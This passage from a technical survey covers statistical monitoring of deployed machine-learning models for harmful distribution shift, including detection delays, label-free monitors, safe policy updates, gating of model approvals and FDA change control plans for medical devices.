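With 1,000 labeled requests, uncertainty about the original risk takes up half of the gap between 0.25 and 0.3. Podkopaev and Ramdas also allow a fixed limit, which doesn't require estimating the original risk. However, exceeding a fixed limit doesn't show that performance has fallen, since a service whose error rate had always been 0.3 would also exceed it.

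To protect minorities, the operator can run one test for each group. With 20 groups, the operator must divide δ_T by 20 to keep the same total false-alarm probability, which raises the evidence each test needs by about 80%. Collecting a given number of outcomes also takes 20 times as long for a group that sends 500 requests a day as for the whole service.

### How a good record delays the alarm

The test monitors the average risk since deployment, so a long good period delays the alarm. If the error rate is 0.2 for 10,000 requests and then rises to 0.3, the average exceeds the threshold of 0.276 only after nearly 32,000 more requests, more than three days later. By then the service has had about 3,200 more failures than it would have had at the old rate.

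Podkopaev and Ramdas's remedy is to start a new test at every request and raise an alarm as soon as any test does. Lorden showed that the ARL is then at least 1/δ, where δ is the false-alarm probability of each test. In the example with 1,000 labeled requests, setting δ_T to 0.001 gives an ARL of at least 1,000 if the upper bound on the original risk is correct. Detecting a rise to 0.3 then takes at most about 4,900 requests on average, however late the rise comes. In exchange, the operator gives up the limit on the total probability of a false alarm.

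Some methods test the risk at each moment instead of its running average. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) does this with a betting-based test, which it applies to the error rate of outlier detectors and to how often prediction sets miss the correct answer.

### Which shifts turned out to be harmful

People are poor judges of which changes will hurt a model. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a small neural network on clean images of handwritten digits, then fed it distorted ones, with a tolerance of 10 percentage points. Only moving the digits within the image consistently raised the alarm, though this is arguably the mildest distortion to the human eye. The result held for five separately trained networks. In a second experiment, the model gave a set of candidate labels for each photograph, and the tolerance was a 5-point fall in how often the set contained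 the correct label. Of three levels of added fog, only the heaviest consistently raised the alarm.

They also tested conformal martingales, the betting method that detects any departure from exchangeability. In one slow drift, the share of one class rose from 10% to 45%, which did not harm the classifier, and in another it rose from 50% to 85%, which did. The martingales behaved much the same in both cases, even though their scores depended on the correct labels.

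*WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) adapts conformal martingales so that they tolerate some changes in the inputs. If young patients become twice as common, for example, the method gives each young patient's past record twice the weight, then tests whether the new outcomes still look unusual. On medical spending data, a shift in the inputs made the model's prediction intervals contain the correct value more often than before. The standard martingale still raised an alarm, but the weighted one did not.

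A second martingale, which uses only the inputs, helps diagnose the cause of an alarm. If the main martingale raises an alarm and the inputs look unchanged, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. The main martingale needs outcomes, so the method still requires labels. Its guarantee also assumes exact weights, but a learned model estimates them, so an alarm may mean only that the estimate is poor. A corrected version of the paper adds the condition that, given the collection of past observations, their order must not affect the next observation.

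On three datasets, the weighted martingales detected harmful changes after an average of 116, 190 and 173 observations, compared with 537, 603 and 803 for Podkopaev and Ramdas's test with zero tolerance. When both methods used restarts and an ARL of 20,000, the delays were much closer, at 102, 156 and 143 observations against 111, 154 and 193. The weighted martingales should have some advantage, because a test for any change does not have to establish that the loss has risen.

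### Loss of calibration

A model can do harm without making more errors. Suppose an option fails on 20% of requests and a model predicts a 20% chance of failure for each. If the model starts to predict 40%, a rule that rejects requests with a predicted chance above 50% still accepts every request and makes the same errors. But anyone who uses the probabilities to set prices or allocate staff now relies on a figure twice as high as it should be.

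Franck and colleagues monitor calibration with a CUSUM that needs only the predicted probabilities and the outcomes. They describe miscalibration with two numbers, one that multiplies the odds and one that stretches or compresses them on a logarithmic scale. Each outcome adds to a running sum the log-likelihood ratio of the adjusted probability to the original one. If the CUSUM is set to detect a doubling of the odds, a predicted 20% chance of failure becomes 33%. A failure then adds 0.51 to the sum and a success subtracts 0.18. When the predicted chance is 50%, a failure adds only 0.29 because it is less surprising.

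The method assumes that the model starts out calibrated, but neural networks often do not. Franck and colleagues fitted their correction to 10,000 test images that a network had classified as vehicles or animals. When the network was 99% confident that an image showed a vehicle, the corrected probability was only about 66%.

### Why inputs alone cannot limit the risk

All of these performance tests need outcomes, which may arrive late or not at all. A monitor that receives only the requests can't distinguish a world where the option always succeeds from one where it always fails if the requests are identical in both. It raises an alarm with the same probability in each world, so if its chance of a false alarm in the first is at most 5%, its chance of detecting the harm in the second is also at most 5%.

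A lower bound on the risk can therefore hardly ever be above zero if it must hold in both worlds. More data do not help, and neither does the model's confidence, since both fixed models and models that update themselves on unlabeled inputs compute it from the same inputs. Any monitor that detects harm without outcomes must assume something about how inputs and outcomes are related.

### Assumptions in place of labels

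Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues (2024), in *Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels*, train a second model to flag cases where the deployed model is likely to make a large error. Suppose that before deployment the second model flags 15% of all requests, made up of 12% that fail and 3% that succeed. If it later flags 29%, and flagged successes are still at most 3% of all requests, then at least 26% of requests must fail. The method assumes that flagged successes do not become more common, on average, than they were before deployment.

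This assumption held in about half of Amoukou and colleagues' experiments, and the violations were often smaller than one percentage point. The assumption protects only against false alarms. If the provider's model gets worse on requests that look ordinary, the second model still flags 15%, and the alarm doesn't go off.

On US census data, with models trained in one state and applied to others, the method detected 48% of harmful shifts, and 1.9% of its alarms were false. Treating the estimated errors as true detected 1% of harmful shifts. These results are for a version that tracks only the large errors that the second model flags. The version that tests for a rise in all large errors had fewer false alarms but detected far fewer shifts.

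In *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation*, Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2025) extend the idea to models that update themselves on unlabeled data. Their monitor flags low-confidence predictions, and they reset the cutoff after each update using 1,000 labeled examples from before deployment. Their assumption is slightly weaker because it allows the monitor to flag more correct predictions, provided it also misses at least as many additional errors.

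With heavy noise in the images, the monitor raised an alarm within 25 steps for every adaptation method in the main comparison. It also raised one when a badly chosen learning rate made a model assign every image to the same class. But confidence was unreliable for methods that adapt only the model's last layer, and the monitor missed severe shifts until the team replaced confidence with another measure. An operator cannot check the assumption without labels.

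*Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* (2020) assumes that the classes become more or less common while the inputs within each class stay the same. For a diagnostic model, a disease may spread, but its symptoms must stay the same. In wireless networks, Darabi and colleagues hide some of the known pilot signals from the model and check how well it reconstructs them. This check requires assumptions about the noise.

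| Method | Assumption in place of labels | A change that breaks it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Amoukou and colleagues | Flagged cases with low error do not become more common | Users send requests that look hard but are not |
| Schirmer and colleagues | The same, except for an allowance for missed errors | The model loses confidence but stays accurate |
| *Sequential changepoint detection in classification data under label shift* | Inputs within each class stay the same | A mutation alters a disease's symptoms |
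| Darabi and colleagues | The noise is independent, with a variance that can be estimated | Another transmitter interferes |

A monitor may estimate a loss accurately, but that loss may be the wrong one to track. When Darabi and colleagues used reconstruction error to choose between models, the receiver failed to decode 33–39% of data blocks, compared with 16–17% for a conventional method without such a monitor.

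### A few labels instead of none

Labels for a small random sample remove the need for such assumptions. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, let another model, such as a language model, judge the unlabeled cases. They then use the labeled cases to estimate how far the judge is off, and correct for it:

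estimated risk = average judged loss on unlabeled cases + average of (true loss − judged loss) on labeled cases.

The false-alarm guarantee holds however inaccurate the judge is, because the judge's errors cancel on average. An inaccurate judge only makes the estimate noisier, and a weight on its verdicts, learned from past data, limits the added noise.

Adding unlabeled cases sped up the alarm modestly. Zhang and colleagues monitored a language model that answered questions, with one labeled and 15 unlabeled cases at each step. The true average risk passed the limit at step 280. The alarm came at around step 500, or step 450 with the strongest judge, compared with step 530 when the monitor used only the labeled cases. These tests allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm, which is high for most uses.

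In the image experiment, Schirmer and colleagues' label-free monitor raised no alarm. The comparison does not suit that monitor well, because they designed its cutoffs for models that adapt and the model in this experiment was fixed.

The labeled cases must be representative. Labels that come from complaints would overstate the risk, and labels that arrive late may do the same. A lender learns of a default when it happens but can confirm full repayment only at the end of the loan, so the first outcomes to arrive are mostly bad. Waiting until all loans issued at the same time have ended avoids this bias but delays detection.

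Having few labels also slows detection. If outcomes were available for only 2% of requests, collecting the 2,600 outcomes in the example above would take 13 days, and the service would have about 13,000 extra failures in that time.

### No limit on delay or harm

The guarantee limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm, but not how long it can take to detect a harmful change. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (2023) finds that the expected delay is shorter when the risk rises more. The next table shows this effect for the service with 1,000 labeled requests and an alarm line of 0.276, assuming the service sees every outcome and the new rate applies from the start.

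| New error rate | Expected requests until the alarm | Extra failures by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.26 | usually no alarm | no limit |
| 0.28 | more than 90,000 | more than 7,000 |
| 0.30 | about 2,600 | about 260 |
| 0.50 | about 35 | about 10 |

An error rate of 0.26 is harmful by the operator's definition, because it exceeds 0.2 by more than the tolerance. But it is below the alarm line, so the monitor has at most a 2.5% chance of ever raising an alarm. Moderate rises cause the most total harm because they go unnoticed far longer than severe ones.

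Schirmer and colleagues acknowledge that their delays may be too long where late detection does much more harm than a false alarm, and they suggest an ARL requirement for such uses. More labeled data from before deployment also shorten the delay. With about 4,500 labeled requests instead of 1,000, the average delay after a rise to 0.3 falls to about 1,000 requests, or 100 extra failures. But a rise to just above 0.25 can take arbitrarily long to detect, so no amount of such data limits the harm it does.

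## What a guarantee of safe adaptation has to cover

Detection theorems cover only what happens up to the alarm, but a service can do more damage after the alarm than before it. A guarantee of safe adaptation has to limit the total harm over a deployment, including any harm caused by the service's response to its monitor.

Harm here means extra failures compared with some reference. If the reference is the old error rate of 0.2, no service can prevent harm after a change that raises all five options to 0.3. Most proposals therefore compare the system with a trusted fallback, such as the option used so far or a human who takes over. The total has three parts:

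- harm before the alarm, while the service carries on as if nothing had changed
- harm from false alarms, when the service disturbs an arrangement that was working
- harm from bad updates, when the service replaces what it had with something worse

### The three parts in the running example

As calculated earlier, when the failure rate rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the service has about 23 extra failures before the tuned CUSUM raises an alarm, or 52 before the default Page-Hinkley test does.

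The tuned CUSUM has an ARL of about 62,000, so at 10,000 requests a day it raises a false alarm about every six days. Suppose that after each alarm the service tries all five options 100 times and then uses the one with the fewest failures. If the alarm was false and the idle options fail at a rate of 0.3, these tries cause 4 × 100 × 0.1 = 40 extra failures. There is also a 13% chance that an idle option shows fewer failures than the option in use. In that case the service switches to the worse option and has 1,000 extra failures a day. The monitor does not treat these failures as drift, because the service has taken 0.3 as its new normal rate.

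The table applies this to a million requests with five real changes.

| ARL | Tries per option | Extra failures before the five alarms | Extra failures from tries after false alarms | Expected wrong switches after false alarms |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 62,000 | 100 | about 114 | about 640 | 2.1 |
| 62,000 | 400 | about 114 | about 2,600 | 0.03 |
| 620,000 | 100 | about 155 | about 65 | 0.2 |
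| 620,000 | 400 | about 155 | about 260 | 0.003 |

CUSUM's theorem concerns only the third column, the smallest source of harm in the first row. A tenfold increase in the ARL adds only about eight failures per real change and removes most of the harm from false alarms. It also makes wrong switches rarer, but each one lasts longer if the service retests its options only after another alarm. Testing each option more thoroughly avoids that problem but requires more testing after each alarm.

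*Modeling and Controlling Deployment Reliability under Temporal Distribution Shift* (Rahman and Tabassum, 2026) compared policies for updating a credit model on 1.35 million loans. It set the cost of retraining at five units and recalibration at one, so retraining every year for nine years cost 45 units. A policy that acted only when drift passed a threshold cost about 73% less and kept performance steadier, with a modest loss in the model's ability to rank borrowers. The comparison favors the selective policy because the candidate thresholds were based on drift observed in those same nine years.

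### Why an average delay does not cap the harm

The tuned CUSUM's delay averages 227 requests, but some delays are much longer. By a continuous approximation, about one in 30 exceeds 500 requests and one in 100 exceeds 620. There is no maximum delay, because an option that fails at a rate of 0.3 can have a lucky run of any length.

CUSUM provides one cap on failures that needs no assumption about the data. If each failure scores +3, each success scores −1, and the alarm threshold is 52 points, any stretch of N requests without an alarm contains fewer than N/4 + 13 failures. This limits failures in excess of one in four, even if an opponent chooses which requests fail.

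If every fourth request fails, at regular intervals, the sum rises to three and falls back to zero forever. The normal rate is one in five, so the service has 500 extra failures a day and never gets an alarm. When failures are random, a small rise in the rate can also do more harm than a large one because the alarm comes later. At a rate of 0.21, the service has about 200 extra failures in the 20,000 requests before the alarm, almost nine times as many as at a rate of 0.3. Monitors that test for a rise in risk have the same gap.

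A monitor can react to a failure only after it has happened, so if one request can do unlimited harm, one change can too.

A finite cap therefore requires limits on the harm from each request and on how far or how fast conditions can change. For example, if an error rate could rise by at most 0.01 within a day, the first day of any change would cause at most 100 extra failures on average.

### Guarantees that cover only detectable changes

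A theorem can also leave out the changes that the detector misses. Most regret bounds for bandits do this indirectly by requiring changes to be far enough apart to detect. *Trivium* (Chang, 2026) does it through a definition. The paper describes a controller that logs experiments and uses the log to revise a causal model. Its theorem for changing environments covers "CUSUM-detectable" changes, defined as those for which the CUSUM statistic passes its threshold within a time of order log E, where E is the number of episodes. The theorem then concludes that the detection delay is of order log E.

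Such a theorem can still help work out what happens after detection. Whether it applies to a given system has to be tested, and the results of Chang's own audit were discouraging. At the threshold in the released code, the CUSUM reopened the model after 1 of 40 real changes. The most sensitive threshold tested caught 8 of 40 and raised 46 false alarms.

The controller recovered anyway, typically within four or five episodes, because it kept updating its beliefs whether or not the detector flagged a change. Good recovery is therefore weak evidence for a guarantee that depends on detection. In a different test, where the noise grew but the averages stayed the same, a detector that used squared errors found all 20 changes.

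### A budget for risky choices

*Safety Aware Changepoint Detection for Piecewise i.i.d. Bandits* (Mukherjee, 2022) adds a safety constraint to the bandit problem. At every moment, the learner's total reward must be at least 1 − α times what one option, the default, would have earned. The learner knows which option is the default but not how good it is.

The algorithm keeps a safety budget, which is a cautious estimate of how far the learner is above that limit. If the budget is zero or positive, the learner can choose the option that looks most promising or run a forced trial of another. If it is negative, the learner uses the default until the budget recovers. A detector compares confidence intervals for earlier and later rewards. When the intervals no longer overlap, the learner discards its records and resets the budget to zero.

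The safety constraint slows detection because the learner cannot explore while its budget is negative. The delay bound includes a term for time spent on the default, and that term is inversely proportional to the permitted loss, α.

The theorems assume that successive changes are at least twice the detection delay apart. In one of Mukherjee's simulations, with six options, the changes came every 2,000 steps. The paper's formula requires a gap of more than 5,000 steps, even if every option's average reward jumped from 0 to 1. The algorithms' regret was still close to that of methods that ignore safety. But these tests used α = 0.7, which required the learner to earn only 30% of the default's reward, so they provide little evidence about performance under a strict limit.

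The constraint allows more harm than it may seem to. Suppose the default succeeds on 80% of requests and α is 0.05. After exactly matching the default's performance for 10,000 requests, the service could fail the next 526 in a row without breaking the limit. The limit is a share of the default's reward, so it also falls if the default gets worse. Some research on unchanging environments instead requires every choice to be good enough, so earlier successes can't make up for later failures.

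The budget is also less reliable between a change and its detection, because its estimates come from data collected since the last restart and may reflect conditions that no longer exist. The paper also writes the budget in two ways, with either a pessimistic or an optimistic estimate for the option about to be tried, and only the pessimistic version errs on the side of safety.

### Forecasting whether a new policy will be worse

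*Towards Safe Policy Improvement for Non-Stationary MDPs* (Chandak, Jordan and colleagues, 2020) addresses the risk of bad updates to a policy, which is a rule for choosing actions. The goal is that, with probability at least 1 − α, a new policy performs no worse than a known safe policy in a given future episode. An episode is one run of a policy, such as a day of insulin doses.

No algorithm that ever changes the policy can guarantee safe adaptation if the environment can change arbitrarily, because past data then can't be used to bound future performance. Requiring the environment to change slowly is not enough either. Suppose rewards lie between −1 and 1, each step counts 1% less than the one before, and the probabilities of an action's outcomes shift by a total of 0.001 between episodes. The bound that Chandak and colleagues derive allows a policy's total reward to change by up to 9.9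 from one episode to the next. Total reward can only range from −100 to 100, so after about 20 episodes the bound rules out almost nothing.

They therefore assume that each policy's performance follows a smooth trend, such as a sum of seasonal waves, plus independent noise. Their algorithm, SPIN, works as follows:

1. Divide the past data into two parts.
2. Use one part to estimate how a candidate policy would have performed in each past episode, by giving more weight to actions the candidate would have favored. Extend the trend into the future and pick the candidate with the best lower confidence bound.
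3. Use the other part to compute a lower bound for the candidate and an upper bound for the safe policy in the future episode.
4. Switch only if the candidate's lower bound is above the safe policy's upper bound. Otherwise keep the safe policy and collect more data.

The upper bound in step 3 matters because the safe policy may itself have become better or worse.

In a simulated recommender system where users' interests changed with the seasons, the team counted how often each method deployed a worse policy. The target was 5%.

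| Method | No change | Slow change | Medium change | Fast change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety test that assumes no change | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Trend forecast without a safety test | 9.4% | 37.6% | 40.2% | 38.6% |

The test that assumes no change does worst when change is slow, because slow change is easier to mistake for stability. When change is fast, the data vary so much that the test rarely yields enough evidence to switch, so the system keeps the safe policy.

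SPIN slightly exceeded its target in the faster settings. Its confidence intervals are exact only in the limit of many episodes, and it reuses test data from one update to the next, which its theorem does not allow for. The method also requires that past actions do not affect how the environment changes, and that the environment changes without jumps. CUSUM's exact theorem assumes a jump, so an operator cannot combine its guarantee on detection delay with SPIN's guarantee on the update that follows.

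### Acceptable updates that add up to decline

A series of updates can do harm even if each one passes a reasonable test. Medical researchers call this problem *bio-creep* in drug trials. If each new drug only has to be "not much worse" than the last one approved, quality can decline step by step. Similarly, if a service allows each update to raise its error rate by 0.01, ten updates can take the rate from 0.2 to 0.3. A monitor that resets its baseline after every update may never raise an alarm.

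Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated a series of updates to a diagnostic model. They measured its sensitivity, the share of sick patients it identifies, and its specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. An update could be up to five percentage points worse on one measure if it was better on the other. Each proposed model was 2.5 points worse on one measure and 1.25 points better on the other. The measure that got worse alternated, so every pair of updates left both measures lower.

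| Each proposal is compared with | Models approved, including the first | Final sensitivity | Final specificity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No proposals accepted | 1.0 | 78.8% | 78.7% |
| The latest approved model | 9.9 | 71.5% | 71.9% |
| The first model only | 2.2 | 77.9% | 77.8% |
| Every model approved so far | 2.0 | 77.8% | 78.1% |

Comparing only with the first model allows later improvements to be lost, although it looks adequate here. When the proposals alternately improved and declined, that rule ended at 74.9% on both measures, while comparing with every approved model ended at 79.9%.

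The stricter rule provably limits the expected number of bad approvals within a window of time (0.2 per 15 steps in these simulations) by giving each test a share of a fixed error allowance. It also slows progress. When every proposal was a large improvement, average sensitivity over the run was 75.3% under this rule, compared with 79.0% under a policy that approved everything.

The theorem assumes a constant patient population. In one simulation, the ranking of the models changed over time, so a proposed model could look better when tested but be worse on average. The strict rule ended that simulation with a sensitivity of 63.3%, compared with 77.3% for the original model. Feng and colleagues recommend checking that rankings are stable before relying on the rule. They also suggest that human experts review the system every couple of years, because the automatic rule cannot control errors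 indefinitely without giving up much of the benefit of updating.

In more recent papers, each update has to pass a gate. *BRIDGE* (2026) proposes one that blocks false improvements and evaluates it retrospectively on clinical data. It cites two other papers from September 2026. Qian's is about certifying that an upgrade is no worse on separate slices of the data, with the existing model as the fallback. Balachandran's, *Pay only for disagreement*, is about how many labels such a certificate requires. Two models can differ in their number of errors only where they disagree, so if they disagree on 5% of 10,000 cases, 500 labels are enough to compare them on that set. The comparison applies to the population that supplied the cases, so if that population changes, the operator needs new cases.

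### Fallbacks with a known cost

A trusted default is a safe fallback only while it performs well. If its error rate doubles, falling back on it makes no sense. A more robust fallback is to make no prediction and hand the case to a person, provided the cost of doing so is known and stable.

*Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (Feng, 2020) gives a guarantee for systems that approve model updates. At each step, a developer proposes a new model, and the system decides how much weight to give each model proposed so far and how often to abstain. To decide, it runs several approval strategies side by side, from one that always abstains to one that accepts nearly everything, and shifts weight toward those with lower losses. The theorem bounds the expected average loss over the whole period, whatever models the developer proposes. The aim is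 to keep that average below the loss from abstaining plus a chosen margin.

The environment can change at every step, even in reaction to the deployed model, as long as no model's expected loss rises by more than a known amount compared with the recent past. The system also needs a batch of correctly labeled cases from the current population at each step.

In simulations, the version with 12 strategies matched or beat the best of four fixed strategies in all four settings. On ten years of intensive-care records, used to predict deaths in hospital, it kept the average loss near 0.08. Accepting every update without a test did slightly better, at 0.075, because this population changed slowly and retraining usually helped. Feng considers that strategy too risky to use on its own, since nobody could have known in advance that the updates would be good.

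The bound can be loose. In Feng's illustration, with ten strategies, 50 steps and an abstention cost of 0.15, the system can learn nearly three times as fast as under the classical theorem, but only if the operator accepts a bound of 0.30, twice the loss from never predicting. A bound on average loss also allows short periods of very high loss. With an abstention cost of 0.1 and a margin of 0.06, a model with a loss of 0.08 in 49 periods could have the maximum loss of 1 in the fiftieth, and its average would still be below 0.10.

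*Lifetime-valid decisions by continually evolving AI analysts* (2026) also uses deferral to a person. The AI analyst reads a series of studies while its procedure keeps changing. For each study, it can endorse a consequential action, decline it, or pass the study to a human expert. The guarantee limits how often the analyst endorses an action that the evidence does not support, but does not cover harm from wrongly declining to act.

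Staff time is limited, however, so a service that normally passes 1% of its 10,000 daily requests to staff cannot pass on all of them after a change. The fallback may therefore become more burdensome just when the service depends on it most.

### What US rules ask of devices that change

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) used to require a new review for most significant changes to an approved medical device algorithm. Manufacturers now have the alternative of submitting a predetermined change control plan. According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the plan should describe the intended modifications, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their expected impact. The FDA reviews the plan together with the device, and the manufacturer can then make the described changes without a new submission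 for each one.

The FDA first published this guidance in final form in December 2024, as the law firm Ropes & Gray reported, and the current version dates from August 2025. It consists of recommendations, and FDA guidance does not create legally enforceable responsibilities, as the law firm Knobbe Martens notes.

A plan can cover retraining, a new model architecture, compatibility with new equipment and slight adjustments to the intended use, according to *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024). The device must remain safe and effective under the expected conditions of use, as measured by specifications set in advance. The plan therefore deals mainly with bad updates. Unexpected changes in the environment are harder to plan for, and a modification outside the plan may still need a new submission.

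The rules leave much of the statistical work to the manufacturer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) examines the case where a language model judges which update is better. The guidance calls for justified reference standards and for test data kept separate from development, but it sets no validation thresholds for such judges. In August 2026 the FDA requested comments on a discussion paper about devices that use generative AI, including how to monitor them once they are on the market. In the discussion paper, the FDA suggests retesting modified devices on a benchmark and asks how to evaluate a machine that supervises another, but it does not specify what evidence a change selected by an AI judge would need.

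Other regulators may take a similar approach. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt change control plans, according to the Regulatory Affairs Professionals Society.

### Evidence that only the new environment can supply

All these proposals face the same difficulty after the environment changes. Evidence that a new policy is safe has to reflect the new environment, and the most direct way to collect that evidence is to use the policy there before anyone knows whether it is safe.

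Suppose a service's current option fails on 30% of requests, and its operators want evidence at the 5% level that an alternative fails less often. If the alternative's true error rate is 0.2, each try provides 0.0257 units of evidence on average, so the trial takes about log 20/0.0257, or 117 tries. A trial of that length is acceptable when a failure means a poor answer.

Showing that a serious failure is rare takes many observations. To show with 95% confidence that a policy causes a fatal error less than once in 10,000 uses, an operator needs about 30,000 uses without a fatal error. A service with 10,000 requests a day would reach that number in three days, but a clinic with ten patients a day would need more than eight years, and the environment would probably have changed again by then.

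Several methods reduce the risk, but each depends on a further assumption. SPIN learns about a new policy from records of old ones, which works only if the old policies gave every action a nonzero probability, so the risk of exploring is only moved to an earlier time. SPIN also assumes that the trend will continue. A new classifier can run in the background without acting, but with bandit feedback this fails for the same reason as a frozen copy used for monitoring. Simulations and old test cases avoid live risk, but someone has to know that they still resemble the new conditions.

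The table shows how far the theorems reach for each part of the harm.

| Part of the harm | What theorems limit | What remains open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Before the alarm | The average delay after an abrupt change between known distributions | A cap for small, slow or hidden changes |
| From false alarms | How often they occur | The harm done by each response |
| From bad updates | The chance of a worse policy under a smooth trend, or the number of bad approvals in a constant population | Updates after an abrupt change, especially with bandit feedback |

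Combining the rows does not produce a guarantee for the whole course of adaptation, because their assumptions conflict. Feng's theorem on abstention comes closest, since it bounds the average loss over the entire period, including losses from delay and bad updates. It needs no change detector, but it requires a limit on how fast conditions can change, fresh labels at every step and a fallback whose loss stays constant. A service with bandit feedback cannot supply those labels for options it does not try.
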